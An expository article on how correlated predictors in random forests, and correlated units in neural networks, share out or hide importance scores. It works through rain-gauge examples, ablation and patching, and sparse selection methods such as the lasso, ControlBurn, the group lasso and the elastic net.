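# Do correlated units hide each other's importance in neural networks, and can group-sparse selection find them?

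## What importance scores measure in forests and in neural networks

An importance score measures how much a model's output depends on one part of the model. Statisticians compute these scores for a model's input variables, or predictors. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, compute them for single neurons and other internal parts. Both groups generally rank the parts by score, keep the highest-ranked ones, and treat the rest as minor.

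That can go wrong when predictors are correlated. Suppose an agronomist predicts the wheat yield of several hundred fields from soil acidity and the readings of five rain gauges standing side by side in each field. Rainfall explains 50 per cent of the variation in yield, and acidity, which is unrelated to rainfall, explains 20 per cent. A random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, will assign roughly 10 per cent to each gauge and 20 per cent to acidity. Acidity therefore ranks first, although any one gauge would rank first if the other four were removed.

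*ControlBurn* (Liu, Xie and Udell, 2021) calls this correlation bias and counters it with a penalty that removes trees from the forest. Many neurons in a large network respond to nearly the same inputs, so their importance scores may be biased in the same way. Whether they are depends on what the scores measure, which differs between forests and networks.

### Trees, forests and impurity importance

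A decision tree sorts observations by a series of threshold tests, each on one predictor. At each step, the training algorithm picks the test that makes the labels within each resulting group as similar as possible. An impurity index measures how mixed the labels are.

Suppose 50 of 100 fields have a good harvest and 50 have a poor one. For two classes, the Gini index, a common choice of impurity measure, is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of good harvests. It starts at 0.5. The test "more than 300 mm of rain" puts 40 fields on the dry side, 8 of them good, and 60 on the wet side, 42 of them good. The dry side has an impurity of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the wet side 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the average weighted by size is 0.38. The gauge used in the test gets credit for the reduction of 0.12. Suppose the tree next splits the wet side on acidity, into two groups of 30 with 27 and 15 good harvests.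 Impurity there falls from 0.42 to 0.34. Only 60 per cent of the fields reach this split, so acidity gets a credit of 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048.

In general, a split of a node t into a left part L and a right part R earns

p(t) × [ i(t) − (N_L / N_t) i(L) − (N_R / N_t) i(R) ],

where i is the impurity, N counts observations and p(t) is the share of all observations that reach the node. A predictor's impurity importance, or mean decrease in impurity (MDI), is the sum of these credits over all splits that use it, averaged over the trees of the forest.

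In the example, the credits add up to 0.168, which is the initial impurity of 0.5 minus the 0.332 that remains in the three end groups. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proves in general that when the labels are numerical and the impurity is variance, the scores from one tree add up to the variance of the labels minus the tree's remaining squared error on its training data. For two correlated predictors in a simple linear model, Scornet can determine their total score but not how it is divided between them. Two equally good trees may divide it very differently.

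A forest divides the credit more evenly among the gauges. It grows each tree on a random resample of the data and allows each split only a random subset of the predictors, so different gauges are available at different splits. Without this randomness, a gauge slightly better than its neighbours could be chosen at every split, and the others would score zero. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), following the tree literature, calls this masking. The total credit stays the same even then, because the chosen gauge gets whatever the others lose.

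### Neurons, attention heads and latents

Nothing in a neural network keeps such a ledger. The network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before:

activation = σ(b + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …).

The t's are the incoming activations. Training sets the weights w and the bias b, and σ is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

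Language models also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize", the raw score from which the model computes that word's probability.

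Most neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A concept then corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across several neurons. In some of the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), each concept corresponds to a pair of neurons. Some neurons do respond to a single concept, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that both kinds can occur in the same layer.

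Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies this method to a language model. Each learned direction is called a latent. Neurons, attention heads and latents all count as units here because a researcher can score them one at a time.

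### Ablation, patching and gradients

The simplest way to score a unit is ablation, which means replacing its activation, running the rest of the network and measuring the change in the output. The replacement may be zero, the unit's average over a data set, or its value on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that values from other inputs are better because zeros and averages both push the network into states that no real input produces, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the unit's function.

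Patching makes the comparison more exact. Heimersheim and Nanda take two prompts that differ in one respect, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They save the activations from one run, write some of them into the other, and measure how far the answer moves between "Rome" and "Paris". A unit that only detects that the sentence is in English scores zero, because it behaves the same way in both runs. One prompt is called clean and the other corrupted. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run and finds units that are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run and finds units that are sufficient to restore it.

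This requires a separate run for every unit, which takes a lot of compute when there are millions. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores neurons this way. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses zero as the comparison value, so the score is activation times gradient and takes a single backward pass to compute. Both estimates assume that the output keeps changing at the same rate as the activation moves away from its current value, but the true response may be nonlinear.

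### Correlated, interchangeable or spread out

It is common to call neurons "redundant", and the word runs together three conditions that can occur separately.

Two units have correlated activations if they tend to be high on the same inputs. We can measure this by recording activations, without changing the network, but the correlation doesn't show how later layers use the units. One of two perfectly correlated neurons may have outgoing weights of zero, so that removing it wouldn't change the output, or the next layer may depend on both.

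Units are substitutes if any one of them can do the job when the others are gone. Heimersheim and Nanda compare them to the inputs of an OR gate, whose output is right if either A or B is right. Noising only one input changes nothing because the other is still intact, but denoising either one restores the output. With an AND gate, noising finds both inputs and denoising finds neither. Substitutes need not be correlated. For example, some attention heads act as backups that do little in an ordinary run and take over the task only after a disruption elsewhere.

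A concept can also be spread over many neurons, as superposition implies. Each neuron then contributes part of the direction that represents the concept, and removing a neuron removes its part. The other neurons don't compensate for the loss, so the neurons are not substitutes for one another. They may also correlate only weakly, since each also responds to other concepts.

### Dilution and masking

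Suppose that five neurons together raise the right answer's logit by 5 over the wrong answer's, and that this accounts for the whole difference between the two. In one network each neuron adds 1. In another, all five feed a later neuron that adds the full 5 as soon as any one of them is active, and adds no more when all are. The ablation scores look like this:

| | Each neuron ablated alone | Sum of the five scores | All five ablated together |
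|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Masking | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |

Dilution divides the group's importance among its members, so each score is small, but the scores still add up to the group's importance. In masking, each member scores near zero because the others compensate for its absence, so the scores add up to much less than the group's importance. This is more serious than masking in trees, where credit moves from one predictor to another and none is lost.

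An independent neuron worth 2 logits outranks every member of the group in both networks, just as soil acidity outranks the gauges. Someone who knows or guesses the group can add up its members' scores under dilution, but under masking the members have no individual importance to add up, and only intervening on several at once reveals the group's 5 logits. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ablated neurons cumulatively for this reason. More recently, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) grouped neurons with the help of gradient scores and then ablated whole groups.

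Some apparent masking comes from the choice of scale. Contributions roughly add in logits, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences, but they do not add in probabilities. If the diluted group described earlier is in a model that chooses between two answers, a logit difference of 5 gives the right answer a probability of 99.3 per cent. Ablating one neuron lowers this to 98.2 per cent, a loss of about 1.1 percentage points. Five such losses total less than 6 points, but ablating all five neurons together lowers the probability to 50 per cent. The group therefore looks masked in probabilities, even though it is perfectly diluted in logits.

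### Scores from fitting and scores from intervening

*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) lists gradient scores for neural networks beside impurity importance for forests, and warns that correlation often distorts importance scores, particularly when the aim is to interpret the process that generated the data. That qualification matters for the rain gauges because their low scores arise during fitting. As the forest grows, the algorithm chooses among predictors, and the correlations among them affect how often it chooses each. In ablation, the experimenter keeps the trained network's weights fixed and measures what that particular network does when one unit takes a different value.

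Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of computing Shapley values for a fixed linear model. A Shapley value credits a predictor with its average contribution over all the orders in which the predictors' values could become known. Suppose the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every predictor has mean 0 and variance 1, and all three equal 1. In the interventional version, the analyst sets the known values and leaves the distribution of the other predictors alone. The credits are then 1, 2 and 3, each predictor's coefficient times its distance from the mean, however strongly the predictors correlate. In the observational version, learning x₂ also gives information about x₃ if the two correlate, so credit shifts between them. For normally distributed predictors with a correlation of 0.8 between x₂ and x₃, their credits become 2.4 and 2.6. Even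 a predictor with a coefficient of zero can receive observational credit if it correlates with one that the model uses. Chen and colleagues describe interventional credit as true to the model and observational credit as true to the data, and argue that the choice between them depends on the application.

Correlated activations therefore cannot, by themselves, suppress an intervention-based score. If the later layers only add up the neurons' contributions, ablating a neuron and measuring the change in the logit gives that neuron's own contribution, even if its activations are correlated with those of other neurons. Substitution between units can suppress the score, depending on how the later layers combine them. Training is also a fitting process, though, and it may have divided one job among five neurons. An ablation score of one fifth of the job's total effect would then be correct for a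 single neuron but misleading about the importance of the job.

Forests and networks also overlap in how importance is measured in them. Researchers often record a network's activations and fit a second model, such as a regression, that predicts some property of the input from them. The units are then predictors in the ordinary statistical sense, so the problem with the gauges can recur in full. Forests, in turn, have a score that involves an intervention. Permutation importance shuffles one predictor's values after fitting and measures the loss of accuracy. Fitting determines how heavily the forest relies on each gauge, and shuffling tests one gauge while its neighbours remain intact. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) derives that, for a group of equally correlated predictors, this score falls towards zero faster the larger the group is.

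This leaves two questions about trained networks. The first is whether the scores of single units understate their group's importance and, if so, whether through dilution or masking. The second is whether group-sparse selection, which penalises groups of units so that each group is kept or dropped whole, would correct this. A method can detect that a group matters without identifying all its members, and whether that is enough depends on the goal. An agronomist who needs a forecast can keep one of five correlated gauges and ignore the rest. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a network may have to find every neuron in the group, since any one left in place could sustain the behaviour.

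## How forests divide importance among correlated predictors

Five rain gauges in the same field give nearly the same readings, so at any split their best thresholds reduce impurity by nearly the same amount. Which gauge the tree uses then depends on the random resample of the data and the random subset of predictors available at that split.

The gauge chosen for a split gets almost all the importance from that split. Once a tree has separated the wet fields from the dry ones on gauge 3, splitting on gauge 1 at the same threshold would separate hardly any more fields, so it would add almost nothing to gauge 1's importance. A finer split of the wet fields can still add importance, and the tree again chooses among the gauges for that split. Rainfall's importance is counted only once in each tree, and averaging over several hundred trees spreads it across the gauges.

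Suppose rainfall accounts for 0.40 of the variance in yield, and soil acidity, which is independent of rainfall, accounts for 0.15. With one rain gauge, rainfall ranks first. Two gauges get 0.20 each and still outrank acidity, but three get 0.13 each and fall below it. With five, each gauge gets 0.08, about half as much as acidity.

### How chance and small differences set the shares

The gauges receive equal shares only if each is chosen equally often. Suppose instead that gauge 1 is always slightly more accurate than gauge 2, gauge 2 than gauge 3, and so on. According to Scornet, regression forests usually consider a third of the predictors at each split, which here means two of six. Of the fifteen possible pairs, gauge 1 is chosen in all five that contain it, gauge 2 in four, and so on down to gauge 5, which is chosen only when paired with acidity. If the first split receives all the credit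 for rainfall, the gauges score 0.133, 0.107, 0.080, 0.053 and 0.027. If every split considered all six predictors, gauge 1 would receive the full 0.40.

*Understanding Random Forests* works out the opposite extreme, in which the algorithm picks the predictor for each split entirely at random. With unlimited data and trees that test every predictor, the importance of predictor X among p predictors is

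Imp(X) = Σ_B [ k! (p − k − 1)! / p! ] × I(X; Y | B).

The sum runs over all sets B of other predictors, k is the size of B, and I(X; Y | B) is the information that X adds about the label Y when B is already known. The weight is the probability that exactly the predictors in B come before X in a random order, so the sum is a Shapley value of information. A predictor adds nothing when B already contains an exact copy of it, so only the first copy in each order adds information. If the copies' information about Y doesn't depend on the other predictors, each of the m copies receives exactly 1/m of it.

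The thesis illustrates this with a digital display that shows the digits 0 to 9 using seven bars. The task is to identify the digit from the bars that are lit. The lower left bar is the most important predictor, accounting for 0.656 of the 3.321 bits needed to identify a digit. It ranks last when five or more copies of it are added to the predictors.

### Titanic, chess and income data

Liu and colleagues produced the effect in data on Titanic passengers. A forest trained on the original data ranked age, sex and passenger class highest. They then added invented values for height, weight, femur length and tibia length, drawn from a plausible distribution that depends on age and sex. The new columns therefore contained no information about who survived beyond what age and sex already provided. In a forest trained on the expanded data, weight and height ranked above age and sex, and passenger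 class rose above age.

Dilution explains why passenger class, which has no near-copies, rises in importance. It doesn't fully explain why weight, a noisy stand-in for sex, would outrank sex itself. Weight reflects both age and sex, so a single split on it can capture some of each. It also takes many values, while sex takes only two, and impurity importance favours predictors with many possible thresholds.

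A second experiment used a chess data set whose predictors describe positions on the board and are mostly uncorrelated. Liu and colleagues took the three predictors with the highest impurity importance and added three, five or seven copies of each, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then selected up to ten predictors by impurity score, and separately up to ten with ControlBurn, and trained a new forest on each selection. The two forests predicted almost equally well on the original data, but the one using ControlBurn's selection did substantially better when the copies were added.

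Liu and colleagues explain the gap by saying that copies of a predictor share its importance, so each copy ranks low. Predictive performance alone can't establish this, because a list of ten predictors can also perform poorly if it contains many copies of the same one. The two faults can occur together, and both result from scoring predictors one at a time.

A more realistic example is the Adult data set, where the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The forest's three top-ranked predictors are age, capital gains and a column called "fnlwgt". ControlBurn instead selects education, capital gains and being married, and a forest trained on these three predicts substantially better. Marital status correlates with many other influential predictors, and Liu and colleagues attribute its low rank in the original forest to dilution.

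The "fnlwgt" column has a different problem. It scores high even though it records how many people a row represents, which has nothing to do with income. Liu and colleagues link this to the known bias towards continuous predictors. *Understanding Random Forests* demonstrates the bias with 120 observations, a random label and five predictors unrelated to it. The continuous predictor scored nearly three times as high as the binary one, because a predictor with more distinct values offers more splits that could reduce impurity by chance. The Adult comparison therefore overstates the effect of dilution alone. Across 43 public data sets, most differences between the two methods were within 0.01 on a scale where chance scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, but Liu and colleagues point out that most of these data sets have no correlated predictors.

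### Weak signals in a large correlated block

Dilution does more damage when the signal is weak, because a diluted predictor may then score lower than one that is pure noise. In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) simulated 250 observations of 100 normally distributed predictors. They varied the correlation among the first 50 from 0.5 to 0.99 and kept the other 50 independent. Only six predictors, all in the correlated block, affected the outcome, and together they explained 10 per cent of its variance.

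The experiment compared four methods that score predictors separately for each observation. LIME fits a simple linear model to the forest's predictions around the observation, TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for trees, and Local MDI follows the impurity reductions along the observation's path through each tree. In averages over 50 runs, all three ranked the independent noise predictors above the six real signals when the correlation was strong. The fourth method, Local MDI+, ranked the signals first at every level of correlation.

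A rough calculation shows how irrelevant predictors can get higher impurity scores than relevant ones. If the block shares the signal's 0.10 of the variance evenly, each member gets 0.002. The other 0.90 is noise. At a correlation of 0.99, the block offers hardly more chance patterns to fit than a single predictor would, so any noise the trees fit is divided among what are in effect 51 predictors. If the trees fit a quarter of the noise, each independent predictor gets about 0.004, twice what each block member gets from the signal.

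Local MDI+ treats each tree as a linear regression on its splits, adds the original predictors to that regression, and refits it with a penalty on large coefficients. It also uses the observations left out of the tree's resample. Liang and colleagues attribute the better ranking to the penalty and the left-out observations. Both should reduce the importance assigned to fitted noise, so the better ranking doesn't show that the method recombines importance divided among correlated predictors.

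Correlation doesn't necessarily distort an importance ranking if all predictors are equally correlated. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* reports impurity scores averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The real signals ranked highest both when the predictors were independent and when every pair was equally correlated, but noise predictors ranked highest when the correlations were uneven.

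### When correlation raises a score

Some papers report the opposite effect, that forests favour correlated predictors. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) simulated an outcome from twelve predictors. Four were correlated with one another at 0.9 and had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent; four of them had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the remaining four had no effect. When the trees could choose among several predictors, they split first on the correlated predictor with a coefficient of 0 more often than on an independent one with a coefficient of −5.

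Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, repeated the simulation and traced the cause. The first split in a tree is based on each predictor alone. The predictor with no effect of its own has a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, because it is correlated with three predictors that do have an effect. The independent predictor with a coefficient of −5 has a correlation of only −0.36. Over all splits, however, the forest used the strong independent predictors slightly more often than the correlated ones, which compete with one another for places in a tree.

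These results are compatible with dilution because copies of a rain gauge share a fixed amount of information, whereas each of the three correlated predictors in the simulation has its own effect. Since those effects have the same sign, correlation makes them reinforce one another. Scornet's theory gives the size of the increase for a simple case in which the outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus an independent term and each predictor is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The impurity scores of X₁ and X₂ add up to the variance of X₁ + X₂, which is 0.17 if the two are independent and approaches 0.33 as their correlation approaches 1. Their average score therefore approaches twice that of an independent predictor with the same coefficient.

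At a correlation of 0.94, the pair's total importance is 0.32, and Scornet constructs two valid trees whose scores for X₁ differ by 0.31. Nearly all of the total can therefore go to either variable depending on the tree, so Scornet recommends averaging over many shallow trees.

### Shuffling and refitting

Permutation importance, the loss of accuracy after shuffling one predictor's values, responds to near-copies more severely. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* considers p normally distributed predictors with variance 1, each correlated at c with the others and at τ with the outcome. If the forest has learned the best possible prediction, each predictor's importance is

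2 × [ τ / (1 − c + pc) ]².

A single predictor has an importance of 2τ², while five near-copies, with c close to 1, have an importance of 2τ²/25 each. Each copy carries a fifth of the prediction's weight, so shuffling one shifts the prediction by a fifth as much, and squared error grows with the square of that shift. In simulations, forests of 1,000 trees matched the formula closely for groups of up to 62 predictors.

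The five gauges' permutation scores add up to only a fifth of what one gauge would score alone. Shuffling all five together, so that they still agree with one another, restores the full 2τ². By the definitions used here, the same forest therefore shows masking in its permutation scores and dilution in its impurity scores. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites Bradley Efron's study of gene activity in prostate cancer, in which permutation scores were low because different combinations of genes supported the prediction.

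Conditional permutation, introduced by Strobl and colleagues, shuffles a predictor only among observations with similar values on its correlates. It was designed to expose predictors that merely accompany an influential one, like the one with a coefficient of 0 in their simulation. It doesn't help with the gauges, because any one gauge hardly varies among fields with similar readings on the other four. Shuffling it therefore changes almost nothing, and every gauge scores near zero. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) describes the method as measuring a more partial kind of importance, closer to what a predictor adds beyond the others. It also introduces a threshold that lets the analyst move the score towards the ordinary, marginal kind.

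Leave-one-out refitting removes one predictor, trains a new forest and records the loss of accuracy. If five gauges are identical, removing one loses no information, so each scores zero. Removing predictors one after another and recomputing the scores each time avoids this. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* gives an example with two predictors that correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.7 with the outcome, and four independent predictors that each correlate at 0.6 with the outcome. By the formula, the pair start at 0.27 each and the independent predictors at 0.72. Once the procedure drops one of the pair, the other rises to 0.98 and ranks first, so the procedure detects the pair's importance but keeps only one of the two.

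*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes removing all the predictors correlated with the one under test before shuffling it. Each predictor then scores as if no others were correlated with it. But a predictor with no effect of its own would also score well once the influential predictors correlated with it are removed.

The table gives these scores for five identical gauges that account for 0.40 of the variance, assuming the forest relies on all five equally. It halves the permutation scores to put them on the same scale as impurity importance.

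| Score | Each gauge | Sum of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Permutation | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 |
| Refitting without the gauge | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation with the other four removed | 0.40 | 2.00 |

### Scoring the group as a whole

Only the impurity scores add up to the right total. Scornet proves more generally that the summed impurity importance of a group approaches the variance the group explains, however the trees divide that importance among the members. An agronomist who adds up the five gauges' scores gets 0.40 and correctly ranks rainfall above acidity. But the theorem has three conditions, and each can fail in practice.

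A group's total importance is reliable only if the group is independent of all other predictors. If wet fields also tend to be acidic, rainfall and acidity share some information, and the trees divide the importance of that information between them as arbitrarily as they divide importance between gauges. Adding acidity to the group would make the total reliable again, but it would no longer measure rainfall alone.

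The group's effect must also add to the effects of the other predictors, without interacting with them. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two binary predictors, A and B, is 1. Neither is informative alone, so in a fully random tree whichever comes second gets the entire bit of information, and each scores 0.5 on average. If the data contains five copies of A, B comes after at least one of them in five orders out of six. B's score then rises to 0.83, and the scores of the five copies add up to 0.17 instead of A's original 0.5. *Understanding Random Forests* reports the same shift in its simulation.

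Finally, the trees must stop growing before they fit the noise. Scornet shows that fully grown trees distribute the variance of the noise among the predictors along with that of the signal, and warns against using such trees for importance scores. In the simulation with a random label, the scores of the five irrelevant predictors added up to one bit, which is all the information in the label. A large group of useless predictors can therefore have a high total score.

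A group's permutation importance has to be measured by shuffling its predictors together, because the sum of their individual scores can be too small, as it is for the gauges, or far too large, as it can be for two predictors with opposite effects. If the prediction is x − z, both predictors have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95, shuffling either one alone raises the mean squared error by 2, for a sum of 4. Shuffling them together raises it by only 0.2, because their effects nearly cancel. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) finds the same cancellation with a different joint score, the average absolute size of the group's combined contribution. For two predictors with conflicting effects, this score falls to zero as their correlation approaches 1.

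All of these group scores require someone to decide first which predictors belong together. This is easy for five gauges in one field but harder for marital status, which correlates to different degrees with many columns of the Adult data. Even a correct total doesn't show which members contribute something of their own. In the Titanic data, adding up the scores of age, sex, height, weight, femur and tibia would show that the group matters for survival, but not that the last four are invented.

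## What the lasso, ControlBurn and the group lasso select

Sparse selection does not need predefined groups. It fits a model with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, then selects the predictors with nonzero coefficients. Depending on the penalty, it may select one of the five rain gauges, several or all of them.

The standard method is the lasso, a linear regression that minimises

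½ ‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σ |b_j|.

Here y holds the outcomes, the columns of X hold the predictors, b holds their coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is only one predictor, scaled to length 1, and ordinary regression gives it a positive coefficient β. The lasso lowers the coefficient to β − λ if β is larger than λ and sets it to zero otherwise. With several predictors, the lasso keeps one only if it explains enough of what the others leave unexplained. Once gauge 3 is in the model, soil acidity still helps explain the outcomes, but the other gauges add hardly anything.

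### How ControlBurn prunes a forest

ControlBurn applies the lasso to trees. It grows a forest of small, varied trees, weights them under a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and keeps the predictors used in the trees with nonzero weights. Because the penalty also shrinks those nonzero weights, ControlBurn then trains a new forest on only the selected predictors.

Liu and colleagues begin with trees of depth one, which make a single split, and train each on a random resample of the data. When the forest's training error stops falling, they move on to depth two, and so on. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d − 1 splits, so it can use up to three predictors at depth two and seven at depth three. In the version they prefer, the trees at each new depth predict the errors of the shallower trees. Growth stops when more depth no longer improves predictions for observations outside the resamples.

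The trees have to be small because the next step can only keep or drop whole trees. A fully grown tree uses nearly every predictor, so on a forest of deep trees ControlBurn selects either nearly all the predictors or none.

The weights minimise

(1/m) L(A, w, y) + λ Σ u_i w_i, with every w_i ≥ 0.

There are m observations, A holds each tree's predictions for them, and w_i is the weight of tree i. L is the prediction error of the weighted forest, and u_i is the number of different predictors that tree i uses. A tree that splits only on gauge 3 adds λ to the penalty per unit of weight, and a tree that uses both gauge 3 and acidity adds 2λ. The second tree stays in the forest only if it improves the predictions enough to offset its larger penalty.

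In a 2022 paper on the ControlBurn software, Liu and colleagues applied the method to emergency-room records with 969 predictors to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The initial forest had 112 trees and used 896 of the predictors. ControlBurn kept ten trees and ten predictors, and seven of the trees used only one predictor each. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted. A forest trained on the ten predictors reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.88 for a forest trained on all the predictors.

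### Why it keeps one representative

ControlBurn doesn't keep or drop correlated predictors as a group, although both ControlBurn papers call the optimisation a group lasso problem. For each predictor, the penalty adds up the weights of all the trees that use it. Any groups in it are therefore sets of trees that share a predictor, and the penalty doesn't use the correlations between predictors. Because the weights can't be negative, the sum simplifies to Σ u_i w_i, where w_i is the weight of tree i and u_i is the number of predictors it uses. This is an ordinary lasso penalty with a separate multiplier for each tree. The software paper divides each tree's predictions by u_i and then solves the problem with standard lasso programs.

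Liu and colleagues report that ControlBurn, like the lasso, assigns all the importance of a correlated group to a single predictor. On the Titanic data with invented body measurements, it selects sex, passenger class and either age or one of the invented columns. They describe the method as ineffective for gene selection, where biologists want the whole group of related genes. They also warn that when predictors are highly correlated, an arbitrarily small change in the data can lead to a different selection. With data from the next harvest, the agronomist's selection could switch from gauge 3 to gauge 1 even though rainfall matters as much as before.

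ControlBurn tends to keep one predictor from a correlated group, but it sometimes keeps more. On a breast cancer data set with 30 predictors, it kept three, and two were the "mean" and "worst" values of the same measurement of cell nuclei. Its penalty counts a predictor again in each tree that uses it, so using a near-copy in another tree adds no more to the penalty than using the first predictor again.

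The software also lets the user define groups of predictors. The number u_i then counts the groups a tree uses, so once a tree has used one member of a group, using the others doesn't increase u_i. This is meant for cases such as blood tests, where one sample provides several measurements. In an example on body fat, the neck measurement appeared more often once it shared a group with the abdomen measurement. But a tree still doesn't have to use every member of a group. A tree that splits on gauge 3 alone has the same u_i as one that uses all five gauges, so this option doesn't recover the group's members either.

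### The benchmark on 43 data sets

Liu and colleagues compared ControlBurn with impurity ranking on 43 public data sets, using every selection size from one to ten predictors. For each data set, they averaged the ten differences in AUC.

Most of these averages were within 0.01 of zero, but ControlBurn had a slight advantage in the mean, and it also did better where the difference was large, which was in only a few cases. Most of the data sets with large gains, such as Musk, German and Sonar, contain correlated predictors.

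ControlBurn also reduces the bias towards continuous predictors, which may explain part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues added a random continuous column to a data set, the column often ranked near the top in the full forest but fell in rank as ControlBurn selected fewer predictors.

The benchmark also can't show whether a method finds all the members of a group. A good AUC is evidence that the method detects groups, but selecting one member and leaving out the rest helps to achieve it, because near-copies waste places on a short list. On data from 49 tumours and more than 7,000 genes, for example, ControlBurn's selections predicted better than the impurity ranking at every selection size, although its developers consider it unsuitable for finding whole groups of genes.

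Pruning can also make predictions worse. *Lassoed Forests* (Shang, Bannon and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary forests with forests in which a lasso weighted the trees, penalizing each tree equally. The lasso improved predictions of California house prices but made a spam filter less accurate. In simulations, it helped when the signal was strong relative to the noise, but when the signal was weak it often failed to select the trees that split on the relevant predictors. The simulated predictors were uncorrelated, so the experiment doesn't test dilution directly. But dilution distorts impurity rankings most when the signal is weak, which may also be when ControlBurn is least reliable.

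### Five identical gauges

When predictors are exact copies, we can work out which parts of the solution each penalty determines. Suppose k predictors are identical copies of one column of length 1, whose true effect β is larger than λ. The prediction then depends only on the sum of their coefficients, s = b₁ + … + b_k, and the error is ½(β − s)² plus a constant.

For coefficients that are not negative, the lasso penalty is λs, which also depends only on the sum. Minimising ½(β − s)² + λs gives

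s = β − λ.

The copies can divide this total in any way, as long as no two weights have opposite signs, which would raise the penalty without changing the prediction. One gauge can have all of it, or all five can have a fifth each, and the lasso objective is the same. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove the same for any two identical predictors in a larger model.

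The group lasso penalises the length of the group's coefficient vector, usually multiplied by the square root of the group's size:

λ√k × √(b₁² + … + b_k²).

For a given sum s, this length is smallest, at s/√k, when all the coefficients are equal. The penalty is then λs, so the total is again β − λ, but each copy must now receive (β − λ)/k.

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed, adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the lasso's penalty on absolute ones: λ₁ Σ |b_j| + (λ₂/2) Σ b_j². Squares also favour equal division, and their sum is then s²/k. If β is larger than λ₁, minimising ½(β − s)² + λ₁s + λ₂s²/(2k) gives

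s = (β − λ₁) / (1 + λ₂/k).

The table shows the results for five gauges when β = 1, λ and λ₁ are 0.2, and λ₂ = 1.

| Penalty | Total | Coefficients of the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.80 | Any five non-negative numbers that add up to 0.80 |
| Group lasso, all five in one group | 0.80 | 0.16 each |
| Elastic net | 0.67 | 0.13 each |

Zou and Hastie call this form of the elastic net naive because it shrinks the coefficients twice. (They also omit the factor ½ from the error, so their threshold is λ₁/2.) To correct the double shrinkage, they multiply the coefficients by 1 + λ₂. This exactly undoes the second shrinkage when predictors are uncorrelated, but it raises the total for the five gauges to 1.33, more than the true effect. The multiplication doesn't change which coefficients are zero, so the selection stays the same.

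All three methods detect rainfall no matter how many copies are added, because the threshold for β doesn't depend on k. This is an advantage over impurity importance. Only the group lasso and the elastic net are certain to include all five gauges.

Even then, ranking the predictors by coefficient would bring dilution back. If acidity is independent of rainfall and has a true effect of 0.5, the group lasso gives it a coefficient of 0.3, nearly twice that of any gauge. The analyst has to ignore the sizes of individual coefficients and either check which are nonzero or add them up within the group.

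The same calculation applies to ControlBurn. Five single-split trees, one on each of five identical gauges, make the same predictions and incur the same penalty per unit of weight, so the penalty determines their total weight but not how it is divided among them. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on squared weights, as in the elastic net, but leave this to future work. The added penalty would spread the weight over all five trees and so keep all five gauges, provided the original forest contained a tree for each one.

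### Gauges that differ slightly

Real gauges never agree exactly. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the lasso has a single solution, with probability one, if the predictors' values come from a continuous distribution. But Zou and Hastie point out that the gap between two coefficients depends on the angle between the outcome and the difference between the two predictors. That angle needn't change as the correlation approaches 1, so a tiny difference between two gauges can still determine which one the lasso keeps.

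*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* reports that when the lasso has several solutions, the predictors in any one solution span the same space as those in any other, for almost every outcome. Different lists, such as "gauge 3" and "gauges 1 and 5", can produce exactly the same predictions.

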